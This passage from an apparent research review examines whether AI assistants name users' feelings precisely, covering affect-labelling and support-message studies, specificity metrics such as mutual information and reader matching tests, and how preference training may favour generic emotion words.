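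The drawback may also be short-lived. Nook and colleagues suggest that naming a feeling could make it harder to change at first but help people understand and manage it over a longer period. Training people in finer emotion words is one way to test this. *From Knowledge to Differentiation* showed that people can learn to differentiate emotions better, but in 2021 *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health* still treated interventions against mental illness as a goal for future research. *Child Emotion-Specific Language and Emotion Regulation*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies with 28,925 participants aged 2 to 18, found a weak average correlation (.13) between skill with emotion language and skill at regulating emotion. Regulation was more closely related to understanding emotions than to recognising them. These correlations don't show whether teaching a child the word "disappointed" changes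 how the child copes with disappointment.

### When somebody else supplies the word

In the experiment closest to an assistant's situation, Shamay-Tsoory and Levy-Gigi (2021, *You Name It*) recruited 74 couples and had one partner from each look at unpleasant pictures. The viewer rated their distress after only looking at a picture, after choosing a label for their own reaction, and after seeing a label their partner had chosen for them. The partner's label reduced distress more than the viewer's own, and it worked better when the partner was more empathic.

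This is the best evidence that a word from someone else can comfort people. But a label from a partner also shows that the partner is paying attention, and the comfort may have come from that attention, since the experiment had no condition in which the partner responded without naming an emotion. The role of empathy fits either explanation. Empathic partners may choose more accurate words, or the person reading those words may simply care more about who wrote them. A stranger or a computer program might not have the same effect.

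*Emotional Acknowledgment* (Yu, Berg and Zlatev, 2021) reports six studies in which people placed more trust in someone who acknowledged another person's emotion than in someone who did not. The studies included fieldwork with hospital employees and experiments with videos of two actors in a workplace break room, according to Stanford's *All the Feels*. People seem to take the acknowledgment as a sign that the speaker is willing to spend time and effort on them. In UCOP's *How noticing emotions at work can build trust*, Yu says that acknowledging the emotion earns more trust than acknowledging the situation.

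The researchers give "You seem upset" as an example of such a remark. A generic label may therefore be enough to earn trust. If so, a user's trust in an assistant would be poor evidence that it had identified the right emotion.

### Supportive messages

Communication researchers have studied whole comforting messages, which are closer to what an assistant writes. They rate a message's verbal person-centredness, meaning how far it acknowledges, elaborates and legitimises the other person's feelings. To the humiliated employee, a message low in person-centredness might be "It was only one meeting, you'll get over it." A highly person-centred one might be "Anyone would find that hard to sit through. What bothered you most about it?" In theory, such messages help people talk through their feelings until they see the situation differently, which is a form of reappraisal. In Nook and colleagues'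 experiments, however, putting feelings into words hindered reappraisal. The difference may arise because a conversation gives people minutes to reconsider and someone to do it with.

High and Dillard's meta-analysis combined 23 studies of person-centred messages. Messages that were more person-centred did more to make people feel better, but person-centredness was more strongly linked to how effective people judged a message to be than to its actual effect. The association was also weaker in studies where someone working for the researchers took part in the exchange. People who judge a warm message on paper may therefore overestimate how much it will help.

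Janson (2012), in *The Impact of Emotional Distress on the Perceived Effectiveness*, asked whether the benefit depends on how upset someone is. Participants evaluated messages for imagined situations, and highly person-centred messages improved feelings the most at every level of upset.

Janson also describes a rival line of research, which found that support sometimes works best when the recipient doesn't notice it. In a diary study of couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam, the examinees' mood worsened when they noticed their partner's emotional support. That could be because partners offer more obvious support on bad days, but a laboratory experiment with people about to give a speech also found that obvious help did no good or did harm. That help included remarks such as "I can tell that you could use some help", which cast doubt on the recipient's ability.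 Naming a feeling doesn't have to do that, although "you sound overwhelmed" comes close.

In *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time* (2021), a computerised support provider sent 281 people four messages each. Distress fell over the whole interaction whether the messages were high or low in person-centredness, so some of the relief came from something other than their quality. Further messages continued to reduce distress only if they were highly person-centred, and the rate of reduction was uneven.

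Person-centred messages differ from dismissive ones in many ways, so these results can't be attributed to the emotion word. "It makes sense that you're upset, tell me more" acknowledges a feeling and treats it as reasonable without specifying it. To test the effect of precision, researchers would have to send people who feel humiliated messages that are identical except that some say "upset" and others say "humiliated". None of the studies of labels, trust and support described above did this.

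Psychotherapy research gives another reason to be cautious about crediting the word itself. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) examined therapists' expressions of their understanding of what a client had said or felt. Across 43 samples with 2,710 clients, the presence or frequency of these reflections had virtually no relation to how well sessions or treatments went. Earlier meta-analyses had found a moderate correlation (.28) between a therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy. The reflection studies counted good and bad reflections together, so skilful ones may have helped while clumsy ones did harm.

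Accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit of empathy either. An earlier meta-analysis by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found that clients' and observers' impressions of a therapist's empathy predicted outcomes better than measures of empathic accuracy did. Feeling understood may matter more than whether a helper's word exactly matches the client's feeling, or accuracy tests may miss what clients notice.

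### When the word is wrong

Helpers often misjudge feelings, even when they know the person well. Romantic partners tend to overestimate each other's contempt, fear and guilt, according to Simply Psychology's *Couples’ Emotional Accuracy is a Dance of Truth and Bias*. An assistant that has only three sentences to go on will make mistakes too, and they are easier to see when it names a specific feeling than when it says "that sounds hard".

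Yu, Berg and Zlatev found that people trusted a speaker who mistook a positive emotion for a negative one more than a speaker who ignored the emotion. This advantage disappeared when the speaker mistook a negative emotion for a positive one. These are large errors, like telling the humiliated employee that they seem pleased. The results don't show what happens when a helper says "guilty" to someone who feels humiliated, an error a capable assistant is more likely to make. If naming a feeling partly creates it, as the theory behind Nook and colleagues' explanation holds, a user who is unsure what they feel might accept "guilty" and start looking for something they did wrong.

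How the helper responds after a wrong guess seems to matter a great deal. Elliott and colleagues describe a therapy session in which the therapist guessed wrongly about a client's self-criticism and missed signs that the client was about to disagree, which led to a small rupture in their relationship. In a contrasting session, therapist and client reached a shared understanding. Elliott and colleagues recommend treating a reflection as one step in an exchange in which the client hints at a feeling, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client, as the authority on what they feel, confirms or corrects it.

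This favours tentative wording. "Was it humiliating, or more that you felt you'd let people down?" offers two precise descriptions and lets the person reject both. It also avoids settling on an interpretation too early. However, the support for tentative wording comes from close readings of therapy transcripts, not from a trial that compared questions with statements. Someone who is exhausted may also not want to answer a question. An assistant could reasonably name a feeling outright when the message makes it clear and ask when it does not.

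### Which distinctions matter most

None of these experiments ranks emotional distinctions by how much they matter to the person whose feeling is being named. The ranking here is an inference, based on the assumption that a distinction matters most when getting it wrong would send the person towards the wrong next step.

Confusing a pleasant feeling with an unpleasant one is the worst error, and Yu, Berg and Zlatev's results give this some direct support. The next worst is confusing two unpleasant emotions that call for different responses.

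| Emotion | What it is usually about | A sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Something the person did | Apologise or put it right |
| Shame | What the person thinks they are | Talk to someone who won't look down on them |
| Anger | A wrong that someone did | Object, or ask for a change |
| Hurt | A relationship that matters | Say so, and find out where they stand |
| Fear | Something that may happen | Prepare for it or prevent it |
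| Grief | Something already lost | Mourn, with company if they want it |

In the two test messages about the manager, the employee whose colleague took the blame has someone to thank and something to own up to. The employee whose colleagues laughed has nobody to apologise to, so a reply that treated their feeling as guilt would mislead them. Calling either employee "upset" wouldn't mislead them, but it wouldn't help them decide what to do.

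The correlational research described earlier fits this ranking only in part, since its evidence on guilt and shame is uncertain.

Differences in intensity matter least. "Annoyed", "angry" and "furious" all concern a wrong that someone did, so an assistant that confuses them misjudges the person's mood but not their problem. Intensity can still affect whether to name a feeling at all, because labelling feelings increased people's distress at mildly unpleasant pictures. It can also affect what help someone needs, since a person who is "hopeless" rather than just "sad" may be in danger and may need urgent help more than comfort.

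## How to measure whether a reply is specific to a feeling

A measure of specificity should fall when an assistant gives a guilty user and a humiliated user the same reply, because that reply doesn't help either of them choose a next step. It should not fall merely because everyone who feels humiliated gets the same good answer. Most existing measures of language models' output fail one or both requirements because researchers designed them to capture variety or overall quality. Mutual information between the user's emotion and the assistant's emotion word comes closest to meeting both, and a test in which readers match replies to messages covers most of what it misses.

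### Counting words and weighing their rarity

The simplest measure is the number of distinct emotion words in a set of replies. Researchers also count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n words in a row. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so Karouzos and colleagues measured varied wording with a score that allows for length, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). In its usual form,

EAD = D / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C))

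where D is the number of distinct items in the replies, C is the total number of items and V is the number of items available. The denominator is the number of distinct items that C random draws would produce on average. Suppose an assistant uses words from a list of 20 emotion words 40 times. Random draws would produce about 17 different words, so an assistant that used only 8 would score 0.46.

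A low count of different emotion words can reveal that an assistant relies on a few stock words. But the count doesn't depend on who received which word, so choosing words at random would raise it. Counts are not very informative about people either. In *Using freely generated labels instead of rating scales to assess emotion* (2025), participants repeatedly described their current emotion in their own words. The number of different words they used was related to the balance and spread of the emotions they reported at the end of the day, but not to other measures of emotional functioning.

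Word rarity comes closer to the difference between "upset" and "humiliated". *An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity* (2016) uses inverse document frequency:

idf(w) = log(N / n)

where N is the number of sentences in a reference collection and n is the number that contain the word w. A sentence's score is the average over its words. If 200 of 1,000 sentences contain "upset" and 10 contain "humiliated", the words score 1.6 and 4.6 (using natural logarithms). *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses them to steer a chatbot away from dull lines such as "I like all kinds of music."

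Rarity can detect a general move from narrow words to broad ones, but it doesn't measure whether a word fits the feeling. "Humiliated" scores 4.6 even when the assistant says it to the sibling who forgot a birthday. An unusual noun elsewhere in the reply can also raise the average. Researchers have to keep the reference collection fixed, because if they recalculated rarity from each model's own replies, "humiliated" would score higher as the model used it less.

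*Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) instead defines specificity as how well a reply fits the conversation so far, regardless of how concrete its language is. The score is the probability that a separate dialogue model assigns to the reply as the next turn. This is closer to the definition used here, but "That sounds really hard" is a probable reply to almost any sad message, so it could score well after all of them.

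### Comparing meanings with embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 replies to each prompt and averaged the distance between every pair of their embeddings. A result of 0 means all 16 replies had the same meaning.

They also calculated the Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of different replies:

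Vendi = exp(Σ λ × log(1/λ))

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between replies, divided by the number of replies. They show how variation among the replies is spread across independent directions. For sixteen replies, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 16 if they are unrelated. The average score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models.

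Embeddings capture the similarity in meaning between "mortified" and "humiliated", which word counts can't do. But they also represent everything else in the reply. Two replies about a lost promotion may have similar embeddings even if one contains "cheated" and the other "ashamed". Replies about a promotion and a birthday may be far apart even if both contain "upset". Distances between replies to different users may therefore mostly reflect the topic.

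### Agreement with the emotion the writer reported

None of these measures shows whether the assistant has understood the user. One way to check is to compare the assistant's word for the feeling with the writer's own. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) hid the emotion words that Reddit users had applied to themselves and asked models to fill them in. It measured exact matches, and also broke each word down into eight basic emotions so that a near-synonym counted as a smaller error than an unrelated word.

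This gives each message a right answer, but that answer may be vague. In *Another Differentiated Look at Emotions* (Potthoff, Wabnegger and Schienle, 2026), 151 people watched short videos of actors giving them feedback, such as "I can't bear you", and described their feelings. After negative feedback, an average of 25 per cent of the adjectives were unspecific, like "bad". A model that answered "humiliated" where the writer had put "bad" would lose marks for being more precise. Filling in a blank also doesn't show whether the model would have named a feeling unprompted, and supplying the opening of a reply has the same problem.

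Readers' labels are an alternative, but readers often disagree. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, used a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people. All the labellers chose the same emotion for only 13.6 per cent of the comments. Inoshita and colleagues treat this disagreement as information and compare the full spread of people's labels, p, with the spread of a model's labels, q:

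JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here m is the average of p and q, and KL is the divergence used in the KL penalty. The result, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ranges from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads with no overlap. If three of five readers think the user who eats alone is lonely and two think they are homesick, a model that gives those labels in the same proportions scores 0. This model matches the readers perfectly, but it may still label a lonely user "homesick".

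### Ratings by people and by models

Researchers can also ask people whether a reply shows understanding. This measure is closer to what users want, but a reply can earn a high rating without being specific. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people rated replies to 101 Reddit posts that asked for support. The replies by three language models followed a template, yet they averaged 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a psychology background.

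*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also cites an earlier review's warning that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathic regardless of content. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coached people in physical activity, concluded that users without expertise may struggle to distinguish levels of empathy. In many studies the raters are also onlookers, who can judge whether a reply sounds understanding but not whether the person who wrote the message would feel understood.

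Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but its verdicts can depend on how the question is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by asking whether chatbot replies were specific, using five wordings with the same meaning. Agreement between the wordings, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 to 0.55 for GPT-4o. The models' agreement with themselves was 0.89 when identical prompts were repeated. Ten human annotators given reworded instructions on a range of tasks reached 0.80. Combining verdicts from several wordings made the models considerably more consistent.

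A judge model can be consistent and still share the assistant's bias. If preference training makes models favour generic labels, a judge trained in a similar way may favour them too. It could then rate "that sounds overwhelming" as an accurate description of humiliation, and researchers would conclude that nothing had changed.

### Mutual information between emotion and word

The measure closest to the question is mutual information. It expresses how much the assistant's emotion word reveals about the user's emotion:

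I(E; W) = H(W) − H(W | E)

E is the user's emotion, and W is the word the assistant uses to name it. H(W) is the entropy of W, which measures how hard the word is to predict. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible words, where p is each word's probability. H(W | E) is the entropy that remains once the user's emotion is known. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

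If the humiliated, disappointed, guilty and lonely users from the first example write equally often, two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify which of the four wrote a message, so the maximum is 2 bits.

| What the assistant writes | H(W) | H(W given E) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "upset" | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| One of the four specific words at random | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |
| The right word 70% of the time, otherwise one of the three wrong ones | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 bits |
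| The right word half the time, otherwise "upset" | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Always the right word | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |

In the third row, each user receives the right word with probability 0.7 and each of the three wrong words with probability 0.1. The remaining entropy is 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), which is 0.36 + 1.00, or 1.36 bits. Each word still makes up a quarter of all replies, so H(W) is 2 bits and the difference is 0.64 bits.

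The second row shows why a rich vocabulary is not enough. The fourth shows that an assistant that falls back on "upset" can lose less information than one that guesses wrongly, even though it names the right emotion less often (50 per cent of the time instead of 70). Synonyms do not change the score. An assistant that chooses at random from three suitable words for each user has an H(W) of 3.58 bits and an H(W | E) of 1.58, so it also scores 2.

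Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, apply the same logic to whole outputs. They split the total variety of a model's outputs into the variety that remains when the prompt is known and the information that the outputs share with the prompts. In terms of the Vendi score, the two parts multiply:

Vendi = Conditional-Vendi × Information-Vendi

If the four emotion words count as completely different from each other, the random assistant in the table and the assistant that is always right both have a Vendi score of 4. The score factors into 4 × 1 for the random assistant and 1 × 4 for the one that is always right. Jalali and colleagues focused on the first factor because they wanted to isolate the variety that comes from the model, but the second factor is the relevant one for specificity. On whole replies, the second factor would also include information about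 promotions and birthdays. Estimating it may also take very many samples, because the error grows with the size of the embeddings, although Jalali and colleagues offer an approximation that reduces this problem.

With access to a model's probabilities, researchers can score a single reply:

log p(reply | message) − log p(reply)

where p(reply) is the reply's average probability across all the messages. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) averages this quantity to estimate how strongly a model connects prompts and responses. A reply that is equally likely after every message scores 0, so subtracting the average solves the problem with "That sounds really hard".

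Mutual information doesn't measure whether the word is right. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) uses this property to choose between prompts without knowing the correct answers, but here it is a weakness. An assistant could still score 2 bits if it always told the guilty user they felt humiliated and the humiliated user they felt guilty. It could also score 2 bits by consistently using "bad", "low", "upset" and "down", one for each of the four emotions, although no user would know which emotion each word meant. Researchers should therefore also report how often the word was right.

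Small samples inflate the score as well. An assistant that chooses at random from 20 words has a true score of 0, but if it wrote 16 replies to each of the four users, the estimate from those 64 replies would average about 0.75 bits. That is more than the true score of the assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the replies among the users many times and subtract the average score of the shuffled data from the estimate.

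Finally, someone has to extract the emotion word from the reply, which may not contain one. "I'd have wanted the floor to swallow me" conveys humiliation without naming it. A word list would miss that sentence and wrongly count "you have nothing to feel guilty about" as "guilty". A language model can use context, but Inoshita and colleagues found that models agree with people best on emotions that have explicit verbal markers, such as gratitude and love, and poorly on those that readers have to infer.

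### Matching replies to messages

A matching test covers replies that never name an emotion. The reader sees one reply and several messages from people with neighbouring emotions, and has to say which message the reply answers. The reader doesn't know which model wrote it. With k messages, chance accuracy is 1/k, and a corrected score is

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect matching. For the four users, "That sounds really hard" should lead to 25 per cent accuracy and a score of 0.

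The test is closely related to mutual information, because a reader's guess can't contain more information about the user's emotion than the reply and the messages provide. If readers pick the right user 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are evenly spread, the replies carry at least 0.64 bits about who they were meant for. Unlike the calculation from words alone, the test doesn't count patterns in wording that readers can't interpret.

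Research on how people describe objects offers a precedent. *Specificity measures and reference* (2018) found that several scores for how specific a description was reliably predicted how accurately and quickly people identified the object. *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation* (2017) describes an earlier, automatic method that generates a list of candidate replies and ranks them by "backward probability", the probability of the user's message given the reply. Generic replies rank low because they could answer many messages.

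The main danger is that readers will match replies to messages using the wrong clues, such as a mention of the promotion, so the messages need to share almost all their facts. Readers can also correctly match a reply that is plainly unsuitable. They could match "How lovely that they laughed" to the message from the user whose colleagues laughed, but it would be a terrible thing to say to that user. A second group of readers should therefore judge whether each reply suits its message.

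### Measures of how precisely people describe feelings

Psychologists have tried to measure emotional granularity from people's own words, without the ratings that the ICC requires. Potthoff and colleagues used a specificity index, the number of specific adjectives a person uses for their feelings divided by the total number of adjectives. Three psychologists classified the adjectives as specific (such as "hurt") or unspecific (such as "bad"). They agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.69) but disagreed on some common words, including the German for "happy".

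The index would be easy to apply to assistants, and it directly measures a shift towards generic labels. It would also allow a useful comparison with people, who are not always specific about their own feelings. But an assistant that chose specific words at random would score 100 per cent. Coders would also have to agree on whether "overwhelmed" is generic, which may depend on the message.

In people, the index and the ICC measure different things. Thompson and colleagues report that two studies compared the ICC with the coding of people's own descriptions and found no relationship. In one of them, *Measuring Negative Emotion Differentiation Via Coded Descriptions of Emotional Experience* (Williams and Uliaszek, 2022), 307 participants described two negative experiences in writing. How precisely they described a single experience was unrelated to how well they differentiated between experiences.

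Vishnubhotla, Teodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion Granularity from Text*, developed a measure for social media posts that is closer to the ICC. They scored each post for emotions such as anger, fear, sadness and disgust, using a list of nearly 10,000 words. They calculated how closely each pair of emotions rose and fell together in a person's posts over time. As with the ICC, a closer link meant lower granularity. They compared 19,324 Twitter users who had disclosed one of eight mental health conditions with 6,001 other users. For seven of the eight conditions, granularity for negative emotions was lower than in the comparison group. They treat the measure as valid for groups but not for individuals.

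Researchers could test a model by using its replies to a series of users in place of the sequence of posts. The result would be hard to interpret, because random word choice would again look like fine granularity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also removed any word that their list linked to both emotions in a pair. If the list links "upset" to both anger and sadness, the calculation for that pair would leave out "upset", which is the kind of word that matters here.

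One of their checks does transfer well. They found no difference between the groups in how specific their nouns and verbs were, so the gap was particular to emotion words. The same check on an assistant would show whether training had broadened only its emotion words or its language in general.

In *The Promise of Affective Language for Identifying and Intervening on Psychopathology*, Nook (2023) concluded that there was not yet a purely linguistic measure of emotion differentiation, and suggested using embeddings to test whether the words a person uses around "anger" differ from those they use around "sadness". For an assistant, the same test could show whether naming an emotion affects the rest of the reply. If the assistant writes "guilty" to one user and "humiliated" to another but gives both the same advice, the distinction is of little practical use.

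These measures can describe an assistant's vocabulary, but they can't show whether its words depend on the user. Psychologists have to infer granularity from a person's words partly because they have no independent record of what the person felt. Researchers testing assistants write the messages themselves, so they can choose the emotion in advance.

### A protocol

A test of preference training could combine the strongest of these methods as follows.

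1. Write pairs of messages that share most of their facts and never name the feeling. One pair could be "I didn't get the promotion. The panel chose someone with more experience" and "I didn't get the promotion. My manager had promised to back me and then said nothing." The first user is probably disappointed and the second let down.
2. Ask independent readers to label the messages, and keep the pairs for which most readers choose a different emotion for each message. Analyse messages that divide readers separately, because a broad word or a question may be the best reply to them. *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation* likewise argues that a good dialogue system should decide when to be generic.
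3. Collect at least 16 replies to each message from the versions of a model immediately before and after preference training, with identical sampling settings. Repeat this with at least one other model line.
4. Limit every reply to two sentences, since a longer reply has more chances to name an emotion and may seem more empathic. Run a second version without the limit, in case brevity itself encourages generic labels.
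5. Have someone who doesn't know which version wrote a reply reduce it to the words about the user's feeling and blank out telltale facts, such as the manager's promise.
6. Show each reader one shortened reply and both messages, and ask which message it answers, with "can't tell" as an option. Include replies written by people who were trying to be specific. If readers can't match those either, the two messages are too similar.
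7. Compare matching accuracy before and after training on the same pairs. Report it with the mutual information (at most 1 bit for a pair), the share of words that were right and the variety among replies to the same message.

Researchers would need about 290 independent judgements of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. Replies to the same message tend to resemble one another, so the real number would be higher, and adding new pairs of messages would help more than collecting more replies to the old ones.

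## Why preference training could favour common emotion words

If raters slightly favour familiar wording, preference training could make "upset" more common than "humiliated" even when both words describe the person equally well. This is a good reason to expect less variety among replies to the same message. The preference for familiar wording would make replies less specific only if the base model already leans towards the broad word and raters don't reward the narrower one enough to make up for it.

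### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer more familiar, more probable text when quality is otherwise equal. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily read text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues measure the familiarity of a reply by the probability p that a base model gives it, since base models learn which text is usual. They treat the reward as a sum:

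reward = true quality + α × log p(reply | message)

The weight α is the strength of the bias. If α is 0, raters respond only to quality.

The next step uses a standard result about RLHF. Whatever the reward is, the probabilities that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty are

trained probability ∝ p × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. For simplicity, the base model serves here as the reference model. Substituting the biased reward turns part of the exponential into another power of p, which gives

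trained probability ∝ p^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gaps between probable and improbable replies. If two replies are equally good but the base model is twice as likely to produce the first as the second, the trained model is four times as likely to do so at γ = 2. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) makes γ larger. DPO optimizes the same objective, so the result applies to it too.

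To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more probable reply tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 using another (GLM 4.5). When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

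They also examined four other preference datasets. The preferred reply was the more probable one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. In one dataset rated by GPT-4, the figure was about 58 to 60 per cent, so using a model instead of human raters doesn't seem to remove the bias.

Equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more probable and more helpful, so α may partly measure clarity. The comparison across the four other datasets didn't control for correctness. The evidence supports a general preference for probable text, but none of it concerns emotion words.

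### A worked example with five words

Suppose an assistant describes the humiliated employee's feeling in one word, and the base model chooses among five words with the probabilities in the table. If β equals α, γ is 2. The last column is for the case where "humiliated" is 1 point higher in true quality than the other four words, and α and β are both 0.57.

| Word | Base model | Trained, all words equally good | Trained, "humiliated" better by 1 |
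|---|---|---|---|
| upset | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| overwhelmed | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| embarrassed | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| humiliated | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| ashamed | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Effective number of words | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The effective number of words, which is the exponential of the entropy, is how many equally likely words would be as hard to predict as these five. When all the words are equally good, the effective number falls from 4.3 to 3.0, and "humiliated" drops from 12 per cent of replies to 5. When "humiliated" is clearly better, its share rises from 12 per cent to 25, but the replies overall are still less varied than the base model's.

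To keep its original odds against "upset", "humiliated" needs a quality advantage of

α × ln(0.40 / 0.12) = 0.57 × 1.20 ≈ 0.69

β doesn't appear because it scales the bias and the quality advantage equally. In the model of preferences that RLHF normally assumes, an advantage of 0.69 means that raters without typicality bias would choose "humiliated" about two times in three. Raters with the bias would choose each word half the time. "Humiliated" therefore loses ground to "upset" only if actual raters, bias included, choose "upset" more often than not. Whether they do is a question for research on how raters judge emotional replies.

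The example is idealised because it treats one word as the whole reply. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token of complete replies. In a 50-token reply, one emotion word contributes only a fiftieth of that average. If raters responded to the average alone, the exponent for that word would be 1 + α/(50 × β), or 1.02 in this example, and its probability would barely change. To bring the exponent back to 2, β would have to be about 0.011. Raters may pay far more attention to the word that names a feeling than to an average token, but we can't tell from the HelpSteer estimates how much more. The table illustrates the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its size.

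### The most probable word depends on the message

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, p is the probability of a reply given the message. Sharpening therefore favours the word to which the base model already gives the highest probability given that particular person's message, and this need not be a broad word.

Suppose the base model describes the humiliated employee as "humiliated" and the guilty sibling as "guilty" 60 per cent of the time, and describes each of them as "upset" the other 40 per cent. At γ = 2, with all the words equally good, the narrow words rise to 69 per cent, and the mutual information between the user's emotion and the assistant's word rises from 0.60 to 0.69 bits. If the base model instead uses "upset" 60 per cent of the time for both people, the narrow words fall from 40 per cent to 31, and the mutual information falls from 0.40 to 0.31 bits. The replies to each person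 become less varied by the same amount in both cases, but the assistant becomes more specific in the first and less specific in the second.

This typicality bias would therefore make an assistant's emotion words more generic only where the base model already gives a generic label a higher probability than a specific one. Researchers could check where it does by having a base model complete "It sounds like you're feeling" after various messages.

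A preference for words that are common in the language overall would be more damaging, because it would favour "upset" over "humiliated" whatever the message. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a preference in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten openly available reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. More frequent words tended to score higher in eight of the ten models for this prompt, in all ten when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, and in seven when it asked for the "worst". The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the words were.

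One model, though, ranked the rare words "felicity" and "sonder" above "wonder" and "hope", so a reward model can give a rare word a high score when it suits the prompt. Naming a stranger's feeling is also very different from naming the greatest thing ever, because a reward model has to score the word on whether it fits a situation.

### When a broad word is the better choice

An assistant may also have a good reason to write "upset", because a wrong guess may do more harm than a vague one. Suppose the right narrow word is worth +1 to the user, a wrong one −2 and a generic label +0.3. If the assistant is right with probability c, the narrow word is worth on average

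c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−2) = 3c − 2

This exceeds 0.3 only when c is above about 77 per cent. At 70 per cent confidence, the assistant would usually name the right feeling, but the user would still be better off hearing "upset".

The payoffs are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If the assistant asks "Was it humiliating?" instead of asserting that it was, the penalty for a wrong guess might be only 0.5, which would lower the threshold to 53 per cent. This is another argument for tentative wording.

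Less precise answers to factual questions can be much more accurate. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), one model, Ministral, was limited to naming the year when it answered questions about dates. Its accuracy rose from 38 to 75 per cent, because many of its wrong dates were in the right year.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the same idea to longer texts. Its method splits a text into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. It then replaces every doubtful claim with the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. This gave a better balance between accuracy and retained information than deleting the doubtful claims. For the employee, a similar series might run from "humiliated" to "hurt by how your manager handled it" to "upset". But emotions don't form as neat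 a hierarchy as days, months and years. A person can be humiliated and angry at once, and nobody can look up which word was right in a reference work.

Comparing an assistant's replies to clear and ambiguous messages, before and after preference training, would help to distinguish caution from typicality bias. A cautious assistant would use broad words mainly for ambiguous messages, like the one from the person who eats alone every night. Typicality bias could also push an assistant towards broad words when the feeling is obvious. If "upset" becomes more common only in replies to ambiguous messages, training may have made the assistant more careful.

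Instructions to raters can also lead preference training to favour specific emotion words over common ones. Goren and colleagues point out that developers of conversational systems have often told raters to prefer specific replies. Raters who follow such instructions might reward "humiliated" even when the message barely supports it, which would make the assistant more specific but less accurate.

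### How training amplifies a majority

Common words could gain an advantage even if raters had no typicality bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty carries the reference model's biases into the trained model, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. For two possible replies, the standard solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by the probability that raters prefer it, then rescales the results to sum to one.

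In the five-word example, the base model favours "upset" over "humiliated" by 77 to 23 when only those two words are compared. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer "humiliated". With β = 1, the trained model would still choose it only 31 per cent of the time, because the reference model's lean towards "upset" outweighs the raters' modest majority. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the reference model gives one reply almost no chance and the trained model still almost never produces it, even though some people prefer it. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, the reference model often gave one reply in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is partly because the replies differ in length, since longer replies have much lower probabilities.

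A small β produces the opposite problem. With no KL penalty at all, a 51 per cent majority is enough to make the model give the majority's reply every time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain the general pattern:

trained odds = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β)

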